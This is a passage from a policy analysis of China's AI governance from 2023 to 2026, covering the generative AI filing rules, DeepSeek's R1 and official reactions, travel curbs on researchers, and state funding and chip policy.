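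The chip controls also affected the July text. The draft had encouraged Chinese innovation in algorithms and software frameworks, and the final version added chips. It also called for companies to share computing resources. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* linked this to the American restrictions, since sharing lets companies do more with scarce chips. The preference for "safe and reliable" chips also suggests their influence, as Kawashima notes that Chinese procurement documents often use such wording to favour domestic products.

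### Who argued for looser rules

Companies and scholars objected to the draft in unusual numbers. Sun and Zeng list organizations whose comments seem to have influenced the revision, including Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, the computer-vision firms SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes tied to the industry ministry. Baidu, which had offered Ernie Bot only by invitation, lobbied quietly. Legal scholars held roundtables and published alternative wording, much of which appeared in the final text.

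One of them was Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, whom the newsletter Geopolitechs describes as an active contributor to China's consultations on AI rules. She titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase popular in party circles. The argument was well suited to a security-minded regulator because it presented leniency as a way to protect the country. An official reading the phrase in 2023 would almost certainly have understood America to be the country China might fall behind, though the phrase doesn't mention it.

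The NDRC, the economic planning agency, was listed second among the signatories, which suggests that it had gained a say over the rules. Angela Zhang believes that officials who favoured development had defeated those who wanted strict control, and that the compromise was meant to reassure investors after the crackdown on technology companies. On 12 July, the day before the text became public, Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies and praised their industry. Jia and Wang (2023) presented the two events together in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*. But the CAC had approved its revised text seven weeks earlier, so officials were probably using the meeting to publicise a decision they had already made.

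Rivalry with the United States is one of several reasons Angela Zhang gives for the leniency. She thinks the chip controls intensified the rivalry and made Beijing less willing to burden its own companies. She also points to the slump, the state's stake in AI as an investor and customer, and the fact that AI's harms had not yet threatened political stability. The Carnegie analysts give the American lead more weight because they think ChatGPT destroyed the confidence behind Beijing's earlier rules.

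Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag*, take nearly the opposite view, that China was deliberately slowing generative AI down for domestic political reasons. The content rules support this view, as does the slow start to approvals, which only eleven companies had reportedly received by 4 September 2023. The later figures fit it less well, since the CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Fear of falling behind America probably helped critics of the draft rules win and made officials keener to support the industry, but an unworkable draft in a weak economy would have met strong resistance anyway.

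Foreigners disagreed about the rules. Some American commentators expected censorship and compliance costs to hold Chinese AI back, while Sheehan thought that the United States could learn from China's method of regulating one application at a time. Chinese state media quoted the favourable comments. Two weeks after the rules took effect, *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), an article on the English site of the *Science and Technology Daily*, quoted CNN's description of them as a "major step". State media used this praise to promote a policy already in force, and there is no sign that it influenced the policy itself.

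### How a chatbot gets approved

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first decide whether the service can influence public opinion or mobilise society. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject almost certainly can, so the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC.

Jia and Wang noticed that the July text no longer told companies to file before launch. In practice, companies still wait until their filing is accepted before launching. Angela Zhang, writing in early 2024, thought no other country had such a requirement. The filing includes the company's assessment of its own service. Officials can also ask where the training data came from, how much there is, what rules the human labellers followed and how the algorithm works.

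The company uses a technical standard to prepare its assessment. A draft appeared in October 2023, and the standards committee TC260 adopted a first version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), the following February. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards agency replaced it with a national standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The national standard has separate chapters on training data, the model and the protective measures around it. One annex lists the main risks in training data and output, and another, longer than all the requirements together, gives testing methods. The "GB/T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but the filing process makes it binding in practice.

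For the content test, the company needs a large bank of questions designed to provoke forbidden answers. The October 2023 draft set a pass mark of more than 90 percent. By that measure, a model tested on the 2,000 questions in the CAC's 2025 standards could give almost 200 bad answers and still pass. This gave engineers a workable target, whereas the CAC's draft rules of April 2023 had required every answer to be true.

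The 2025 standard covers training data in more detail, with procedures for excluding personal information and for using copyrighted works only with permission. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English translation with a short introduction, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

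The CAC then decides whether to accept the filing. Its specialised teams run their own audits, which focus on how reliably a model gives appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. This priority is visible in the answers users get. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. The model left fewer than 2 percent unanswered. In over 11 percent of cases its answer did not match either the question or its own written reasoning, and the researchers often found language resembling propaganda.

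After release, the company must stop and remove illegal output, correct the model, report to the authorities and act against users who break the law. It must also run a complaints system, cooperate with inspections and update its filing when necessary. Serious violations, or a refusal to correct problems, can lead to suspension.

The filings for 2023 and 2024 covered 302 services. The Carnegie Endowment analysts think approvals sped up because officials had become more confident that companies could control what their models produced. Chatbots may also have proved less dangerous to the party than social media, since only one user sees a chatbot's stray answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, while a viral post can reach millions.

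### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train the country's most powerful model, use it only for its own research and never file it under these rules. The Measures also don't cover companies that use generative AI internally or Chinese companies that serve only foreign customers. An expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account supported letting companies supply generative AI to one another as well. Foreign companies that serve the mainland public must comply, and the CAC can have their services blocked. In the summer of 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

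This leaves a large gap in covering dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm before any public launch. The drafters in 2023 were mainly concerned with what chatbots would tell people. By 2026, Chinese agencies were working on risk frameworks for loss of control.

The Interim Measures also contain no clause on publishing a model's weights. Anyone who builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights takes on a provider's duties, but the rules barely apply to someone who downloads the same weights abroad. Much of DeepSeek's censorship operates in its own app and website, so users can avoid it by running the model on their own computers, though some bias comes from the training and is harder to remove. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity offered a version it had altered to remove the political censorship. ChinaFile found no clear sign that the Chinese government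 was worried about this. If control of political speech had been Beijing's only priority, it would presumably have objected to companies giving away models that foreigners could easily alter. Its tolerance makes more sense if officials cared mostly about what people in China read, or valued the influence open models were winning abroad.

### Labels, a new law and humanlike chatbots

In March 2025 the authorities adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content from 1 September. Companies must add visible notices for users and hidden tags in the file, following a mandatory technical standard, SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Carnegie analysts saw the rules as a possible sign that DeepSeek's success had made Beijing confident enough to tighten control again. But a CAC rule from 2019 already required labels on fake audio and video.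 According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), that rule was probably a hurried response to the face-swapping app Zao, which became the most popular download in Apple's Chinese store within days in August 2019 and caused a public outcry over privacy and misinformation.

In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article promises state support for AI research and computing infrastructure, calls for better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, and leaves the detailed duties to lower-level rules. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, April 2026) presents this piecemeal approach as a strength, with regulators stepping in when a particular use of AI starts to cause public concern.

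That month the CAC published rules for services that imitate human personalities and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and exempt customer-service bots and workplace assistants. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) describes how the biggest consumer apps prepared. ByteDance's Doubao announced that it would switch off its customised agents on 15 July and that users would lose access to the related data three months later. Alibaba's Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and users protested at losing their chat histories. Doubao attributed the change only to product adjustments, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was responding to the rules. Alibaba seems to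 have gone further than the rules required by planning to shut down its other agent functions too.

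## January to July 2025: DeepSeek, foreign alarm and official backing at home

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later American technology shares fell sharply. By the end of April DeepSeek's founder had sat in the front row at a meeting with Xi Jinping, dozens of Chinese government agencies were running the company's models, and some of its staff could no longer travel abroad freely. Foreign alarm partly explains the state's growing interest in DeepSeek, but the first sign of official favour came before that alarm.

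### A laboratory without state backing

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, trades shares using mathematical models and had a portfolio of more than 100 billion yuan by the end of 2021. In 2023 the fund announced that it would explore "the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek grew out of that effort. A Reuters profile carried by Business Recorder quotes Liang as saying in July 2024 that AGI was still the goal. He kept his researchers working on models and largely left apps to others. In 2023 Baidu's Robin Li had argued the opposite, telling Chinese firms to find commercial uses for existing models.

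Osawa and Liu (2025) report in *DeepSeek Weighs Raising Outside Money For First Time* that the company had taken no outside money by February 2025, partly because Liang did not want investors pressing him to sell products. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it received little or no direct state support. It did, however, hire engineers whom China's universities had trained at public expense. When Premier Li Qiang consulted business leaders in January 2024, the AI executive present was Robin Li, not Liang.

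### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1, on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 2,048 of Nvidia's export-compliant H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The saving came from several techniques. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, so each step needs far less calculation. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. They scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which mattered especially for the H800 because its data connection is slow.

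The $5.6 million covers one training run. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that it leaves out earlier research and failed or exploratory experiments, and because it is a rental price for chips, it also excludes salaries. The newsletter Geopolitechs called the figure the tip of the iceberg on the day R1 came out. Still, the number is plausible for what it covers. An independent cost model in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this design. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model.

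R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how V3 first attempted each problem 16 times. A program checked the final answers, and training then made the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average. The model had no examples of reasoning to copy at this stage, but its success rate on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The researchers then added written examples and a second round of training to make the output readable. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the competition, against 79.2 for o1, but trailed it on graduate-level science questions, by 71.5 to 75.7. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

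A later version of the paper puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only chip time. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. V3's licence had restricted large-scale commercial use.

### Alarm abroad

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86 percent. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that this was the largest one-day loss in value any company had ever suffered. Investors feared that AI companies had been spending too much on chips. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier without causing a panic, but since then it had released R1 and a free chatbot app that ordinary Americans were downloading. Marc Andreessen, an American investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". People had earlier said the same of AlphaGo, which shocked China as R1 now shocked the United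 States.

American companies and officials soon had other concerns. OpenAI said that companies in China and elsewhere were trying to distill American models, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* reports that in March OpenAI urged Washington to ban DeepSeek's models and called the company "state-subsidized". That label poorly described how DeepSeek had started.

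Governments mostly acted against the app. Virginia, Texas, New York and other states banned it from official devices, and by March bureaus of the US Commerce Department had done the same (Freifeld, 2025, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*). A group of 21 state attorneys general asked Congress to pass a law. Members of Congress warned state governors that users were handing contracts and financial records to the Chinese Communist Party. Organisations can largely avoid that danger by running the downloaded model on their own computers instead of using DeepSeek's service, which sends users' data to the company.

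At the end of September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation comparing DeepSeek's newer V3.1 with American models. Froman reports in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that the best American model won on almost every test, by 20 percent in software engineering and by a factor of about ten in some security checks, and had a 35 percent advantage in operating costs. The evaluators also counted the modified models that outside developers were uploading to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Since February, more had been based on Chinese models than on American ones. The evaluation came too late to influence Beijing's actions in the first half of the year. It also does not show that foreigners had overrated R1 in January, because American companies had released better models in the meantime.

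### The premier, Xi and the rush to deploy

| Date in 2025 | Abroad | In China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January | | DeepSeek releases R1; Liang speaks at the premier's symposium |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses $589 billion in value | |
| 17 February | | Xi meets private entrepreneurs, Liang among them |
| March | US Commerce bureaus ban DeepSeek on their devices; OpenAI asks for a wider ban | At least 72 local agencies are using DeepSeek; news of travel limits and investor screening |
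| 25 April | | Politburo study session on AI |
| July | | Beijing's plan for global AI governance promotes open source |

Li Qiang's symposium is a yearly event at which the premier hears comments on his draft report to the legislature. The nine speakers in 2025 included a gymnast, a hospital administrator and a specialist in ancient books. Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models. He released R1 at about noon before leaving for the leadership compound, so neither R1 nor the alarm that followed can explain his invitation. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the invitation with the attention V3 had received from AI specialists. Some of those specialists were foreign, and Geopolitechs notes that OpenAI had suggested in December that DeepSeek was only about six months behind. Foreign respect may have helped him get invited, if only a little.

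Local officials were also proud of DeepSeek before the shares fell. On 22 January a Hangzhou government website published *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), which praised the company for cheap, capable models and its standing in "the global AI race". The article doesn't mention R1, and its main example is V2, a model from May 2024 that had set off a price war among Chinese developers.

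Xi's meeting on 17 February came three weeks after the sell-off, but he had other reasons to hold it. He had chaired a similar gathering in 2018, and RTHK's *President Xi attends gathering on private enterprises* (2025) says the new one was meant to raise confidence in a struggling private sector. The guests came from beyond the technology industry, with the founder of an agricultural group among the speakers and a dairy executive in the front row. Jack Ma of Alibaba also attended, which signalled to businesspeople that the technology crackdown was over. Liang sat in the front row, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, but was not among the six executives who spoke. Xi would probably have held the meeting without DeepSeek. Liang's seat in the front row is easier to attribute to his new fame, especially as investors were by then citing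 DeepSeek as a reason to buy Chinese shares.

The rush to deploy the models is better evidence of feedback. By March at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek into their systems. Doctors used it to help draw up treatment plans, hotel groups used it for customer service, and officials used it to help search for missing people. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment see this as a repeat of the local buying spree that followed the 2017 plan. But venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter from a year earlier.

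The priority was older than R1. "AI Plus" had appeared in the premier's report of March 2024, and the 2025 report repeated it, as China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* records. But local officials had lacked an obvious product to adopt. An open-weight model suited them well because an agency could run it on its own machines without sending files to a company.

But DeepSeek had not been the city governments' only choice. Alibaba had released more than 100 open-weight models in 2024, according to Jin and colleagues, and no comparable rush had followed. On the day of R1's release, Geopolitechs also praised a model from MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, as good work that many people underestimated. MiniMax's founder got his own invitation to the premier's symposium a year later. R1 was the strongest reasoning model anyone could download in January 2025, which must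 explain some of the difference. Still, so many city governments probably wouldn't have picked the same start-up within weeks if it hadn't been on front pages around the world.

### Passports and investors

DeepSeek came under tighter control almost as quickly as it gained support. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people familiar with the company who said that its executives had forbidden some researchers to travel abroad freely. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. High-Flyer reportedly held the employees' passports. The Carnegie analysts add that the authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff and directed leading AI researchers more generally to avoid travel to the United States.

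It isn't clear who decided on the travel limits. Osawa and Liu's sources attributed them to company executives, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left open whether the authorities had ordered them. The distinction may mean little in practice, because a company that had just become a national symbol would not have needed a written instruction to know what officials wanted. The reported reason for the limits was that staff might know things the state could classify as secret.

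Confining DeepSeek's staff could protect its secrets even though the company gives its models away, because a competitor can't learn from published weights how to build the next model. That knowledge was mostly in the heads of a small group of researchers. R1's reception abroad had shown everyone, including American recruiters and foreign intelligence services, how valuable those researchers were. Foreign attention is therefore a likely cause of the restrictions, although officials worried about secrets might have recognized the researchers' value from the model's test results.

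DeepSeek did not seem eager to associate with officials. It was absent on 13 February when Zhejiang's party secretary met local technology firms, including Alibaba's cloud division and the robot maker Unitree. The research firm Trivium China (2025) thought DeepSeek was more likely to have declined an invitation than not to have received one. In January, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* had predicted that official recognition could bring state money and contracts but also closer scrutiny, perhaps including a small government stake with special rights.

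The travel restrictions continued after the excitement over R1 faded, and by May 2026 the authorities had extended them to other private AI firms, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The restrictions may have begun as a reaction to DeepSeek's fame, but by then they were a general policy for people who build frontier models.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

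On 25 April Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. He called for self-reliance, including in advanced chips and basic software, and for development that puts applications first. He also warned that AI could bring risks and challenges China had never faced. The measures discussed included technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and faster work on laws and ethical guidelines.

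Both parts of this agenda predated R1. Chips had been on China's list of weaknesses since 2017, and Washington tightened its limits on Nvidia's sales to China again that same April. At its July 2024 plenum, the party had already called for a system to oversee AI safety. DeepSeek probably changed the leaders' mood more than their aims. According to the Carnegie analysts, the leaders concluded from R1 that China had largely closed the gap that ChatGPT had revealed. That would make it easier to demand self-reliance, since Chinese engineers had just done well with second-rate chips, and to discuss risks openly without seeming to make excuses for being behind.

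Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American bans on advanced chips and had never been money. His view that the controls were working was less comfortable for the leadership than taking R1 as proof that they had failed.

### Official support for open weights

In January 2025 ChinaTalk still considered it unclear whether Chinese regulators preferred open or closed models. The government had favoured open source in general since 2017 and had included it in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. But nobody in Beijing had clearly committed the state to giving away the country's best models.

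Companies moved first. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under a more permissive licence than some of their predecessors had. The start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot, which had kept some models closed, became more open. The most striking change was at Baidu, which released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June, although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this largely to competition, because developers who could now get a strong model free had less reason to pay for a closed one.

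Official policy followed in July, when Beijing's Global AI Governance Action Plan promoted cross-border open-source work and lower barriers to using AI. Chinese diplomats contrasted this openness with American export controls and closed models, and spoke of every country's equal right to develop AI. The argument was more persuasive than in 2023 because foreigners were now using Chinese AI products. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than the 15.8 percent for American developers. Some Chinese local governments also began to offer money and other help for open-source AI projects.

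In this case, foreign admiration influenced Beijing at least as much as foreign alarm did. Programmers abroad who downloaded R1 gave Chinese officials a diplomatic success that no ministry had planned, and the officials then adopted it as their own. But Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that a serious accident or security threat could quickly end official support, and Chinese policymakers were already becoming more worried about misuse of open models.

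### Answers to the charges of theft and danger

State media promoted Liang from the start. CGTN, the state broadcaster's foreign-language service, profiled him on the day of the sell-off in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025). Late in the year, CGTN published a fuller reply to the accusations, *Innovation or 'theft'?*, which argues that distillation is a routine technique used by Google, Microsoft and Meta, and that it doesn't copy anyone's source code.

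All of this is true, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's complaint, which was about whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs without permission. The article offers no evidence either way. DeepSeek's use of distillation was not in dispute, since its researchers had openly described training smaller models on R1's outputs. The article is more convincing on originality, pointing to DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of limited computing power. In support, it cites two analysts at Georgetown University who had observed that export controls were forcing Chinese researchers to innovate. CGTN used this American criticism of American policy much as the *Science and Technology Daily* had used CNN's remarks on the 2023 rules.

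CGTN had much less to say about whether the models were unsafe. Its article dismisses talk of a "security threat" as political labelling and cites no safety tests. DeepSeek's researchers addressed the question more seriously in the later version of their R1 paper. They acknowledged that open release creates a risk of misuse, compared R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks, and described a separate system that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service. People who download the weights don't get that screening unless they build it themselves.

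### How much the alarm explains

The Carnegie analysts do not treat foreign alarm as a separate factor. In their theory of policy cycles, the confidence that R1 gave China's leaders favoured tighter control, while poor growth favoured leniency. This was the first time since 2017 that the two factors had conflicted. The analysts therefore expected a mixture of backing and control, and did not predict which would prevail.

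That theory fits the events well, but it does not explain how the leaders came to feel strong. Few Politburo members can judge a model from its score on mathematics problems, but they can understand a $589 billion fall in an American company's value and a call from OpenAI for protection against a Chinese competitor. If such reactions were part of how Beijing learned that China had caught up, then foreign alarm and technological confidence are compatible explanations. The order of events is consistent with this. V3 earned Liang a seat at a meeting that also included a gymnast and a librarian, but the nationwide deployments and closer guarding of the company came only after the panic.

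There is less reason to think that the alarm changed Beijing's broader aims. Wider use of AI, independence from American chips and a bigger role in setting international rules were all official goals before most officials had heard of DeepSeek. DeepSeek also did not remain a special case for long. Moonshot's founder attended a symposium with the premier in April 2026. By then, senior leaders had met nearly every major Chinese developer of foundation models, according to Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026).

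## State money, chips and electricity for frontier models, 2014 to 2026

DeepSeek trained R1 with little or no direct state money. By November 2026, its shareholders included China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and Chinese planners were drafting a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) data-centre programme. Only a small part of the state's AI money is likely to pay for training frontier models. Most of it goes to chip factories, data centres, robots and applications, often over five to twenty years, and some of it is counted in two totals. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for far more frontier training than the state does. Beijing probably affects them more by influencing which chips they buy than by funding them, and American statements and restrictions have affected those decisions since 2025.

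### The main channels

| Channel | Size and date | Who pays | Main purpose | What plausibly reaches frontier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National chip funds | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019), 344 billion (2024) | Finance ministry, state banks, local state investors | Shares in chipmakers and their suppliers | Nothing directly; more Chinese chips later |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan (2025) | The third chip fund | Shares in early-stage AI projects | A small part |
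| State venture guidance fund | Target of about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years (2025) | Central government, local governments, private investors | Young technology companies of all kinds | Very little |
| Central state enterprises' fund | 51 billion yuan (2025) | State enterprises | Strategic industries | Little |
| Local funds | 4.7 billion yuan in one Shanghai batch (2026) | Cities and provinces | Chips, biomedicine, AI | Some, through shares in model developers |
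| Computing vouchers | 600 million yuan in Shanghai (2025) | City budgets | Cheaper rented computing, mostly for smaller firms | Little |
| State data centres | Draft plan of 2 trillion yuan over five years (2026) | Government bonds, state funds, some loans and private capital | Computing for the whole economy | Perhaps a tenth |
| Cheap power | Discounts of up to half (2025) | Local governments | Attracting data centres that use Chinese chips | Some, through lower running costs |
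| Bank credit | 1 trillion yuan over five years from Bank of China (2025) | State banks | Finance for the whole AI supply chain | Little, and borrowers must repay loans |

The estimates in the last column are rough judgements based on each channel's purpose, because the state doesn't publish figures for frontier training.

The chip funds are the oldest of these channels. Beijing started the first in 2014, long before Washington restricted chip sales to all of China, so American pressure can't explain why the funds exist. That pressure may help explain the size of the third fund, which is as big as the first two combined. Fortune (2024) suggests that both American restrictions and recent successes at Chinese chipmakers encouraged Beijing to invest more. More state money may follow, since *China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional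 chip subsidies.

The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI industry fund to invest in AI infrastructure and new technology (Ma and Tan, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, 2025). That sounds more relevant to frontier models, but the fund buys shares in early-stage projects (South China Morning Post, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, 2025), which would exclude most established model developers. zhangxinyue (2025) found that the third chip fund had supplied the AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan, so adding the two funds together counts that money twice.

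Local funds tend to announce much larger sums than the government puts in. In January 2026 Shanghai selected 17 smaller funds to support, six of them for AI. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) gives their combined size as 22.89 billion yuan, of which the city's own funds were to contribute 4.71 billion. The fund for central state enterprises has a similar structure, and its manager planned to supply about 15 of the 51 billion yuan. Caixin's *China Launches $7.2 Billion Fund for Strategic Industries* (2025) reports that the fund has five years to invest the money.

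The data-centre plan is much larger than any of the funds, but it was still at an early stage when Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described it in June, citing unnamed sources. The NDRC and other departments were drafting plans for a network of computing hubs that China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would mostly run. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The $295 billion excludes spending by Alibaba and Tencent, and adding the power grid could raise the total to 5 trillion yuan.

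The planners want the network to serve hospitals, transport and city management, among other things. These uses mostly require running models that are already trained. Frontier laboratories could rent some of the capacity, but an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence expects the economy as a whole to gain more than Tencent, Alibaba, MiniMax or Zhipu.

### Taking one total apart

In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in AI that year (Fintech News Hong Kong, *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025*, 2025). According to Tech Wire Asia (2025), the bank expected $56 billion to come from government and $24 billion from internet companies.

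The internet companies' share has to be subtracted first, because it isn't state money and would be counted twice in any comparison with Alibaba or Tencent. That leaves the government's $56 billion, or about 400 billion yuan, of which the national funds can account for only a small part. If the third chip fund spends its money evenly over five years, that is about 69 billion yuan a year, which already includes the AI fund. The state enterprises' fund and the venture guidance fund started too late to add much in 2025. More than 300 billion yuan would therefore have to come from other sources, such as local governments and state-owned companies.

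Adding estimates of state and corporate AI investment can count spending by state-owned telephone companies twice. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites researchers who expected the technology giants and the three big telephone operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The researchers counted a data centre built by China Mobile as corporate spending, but others could reasonably count it as state spending.

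The next step is to subtract the money for chipmaking. If the AI fund also spends its money over five years, it accounts for 12 billion of the chip fund's 69 billion yuan a year. A fifth of the state enterprises' fund adds about 10 billion. National funds of this kind could therefore put roughly 22 billion yuan ($3 billion) a year into AI companies, including those that make robots or medical software. Alibaba spent more than twice as much on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

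This leaves out local money and state data centres. The data-centre plan averages 400 billion yuan a year. If a tenth of the capacity went to training frontier models, the state would be providing about 40 billion yuan's worth a year, though that share is a guess and the plan may change. A reasonable estimate of all state support for frontier training is tens of billions of yuan a year, mostly as computing capacity that has not yet been built.

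| Spender | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third chip fund | Average year, if it spends everything in five | 69 billion yuan ($10 billion) |
| Draft state data-centre plan | Average year | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) |
| Alibaba | October 2025 to September 2026 | 174 billion yuan ($26 billion) |
| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) |
| ByteDance | 2026, highest figure under discussion | $70 billion |
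| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026, forecast | $725 billion |

The Alibaba figure combines quarterly numbers from KrASIA with the latest quarter from Rao (2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Tencent's figure comes from Li (2026, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*), who reports that it was 179 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. ByteDance had planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) in 2026 (Malik, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*). By September it was considering up to $70 billion and had arranged a $29.6 billion loan (Bianews, 2026, *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款*), which is more than three times the size of the national AI fund.

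Even if ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, the three Chinese companies' total is only about a sixth of what the four American companies expect to spend, though Alibaba's and Tencent's last quarters would narrow the gap a little. The companies' figures also overstate their spending on training, because capital spending includes computers for running chatbots and for renting to customers. Part of the increase in 2026 came from higher component prices. Chinese data centres are generally cheaper to build than American ones, so the gap in computing capacity is probably smaller than the gap in spending, at least before accounting for chip quality.

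### State shareholders and stock market listings

DeepSeek's second round of outside funding, in November 2026, is the clearest case of state-linked money going directly to a frontier laboratory. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites reports that the company raised about 105.5 billion yuan. The investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, or about 8 billion yuan, for about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Telecom also invested. Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which are not state-owned, each put in more.

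The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in the company. The state already owned part of DeepSeek in July, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, who visited that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. OpenAI's old label for the company, "state-subsidized", fits somewhat better now than in March 2025, although buying shares alongside private investors isn't quite a subsidy.

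Zhipu, the start-up also known as Z.ai, took state money earlier, in March 2025, when funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in it. Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Each raised more than $500 million.

Central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, according to Graylin, but companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Foreign suspicion may therefore limit how much of China's laboratories the state can buy. Companies can also raise capital by listing their shares, but Graylin found that Beijing was reluctant to let leading firms list overseas, which makes Hong Kong their main route to international investors.

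### The H20, banned and then unwanted

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its chip controls in 2023. It calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has plenty of fast memory, so it is good at running models that are already trained. In April 2025 the Trump administration started requiring a licence to sell it to China, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences.

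The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. He said that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chips, but he wanted to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology.

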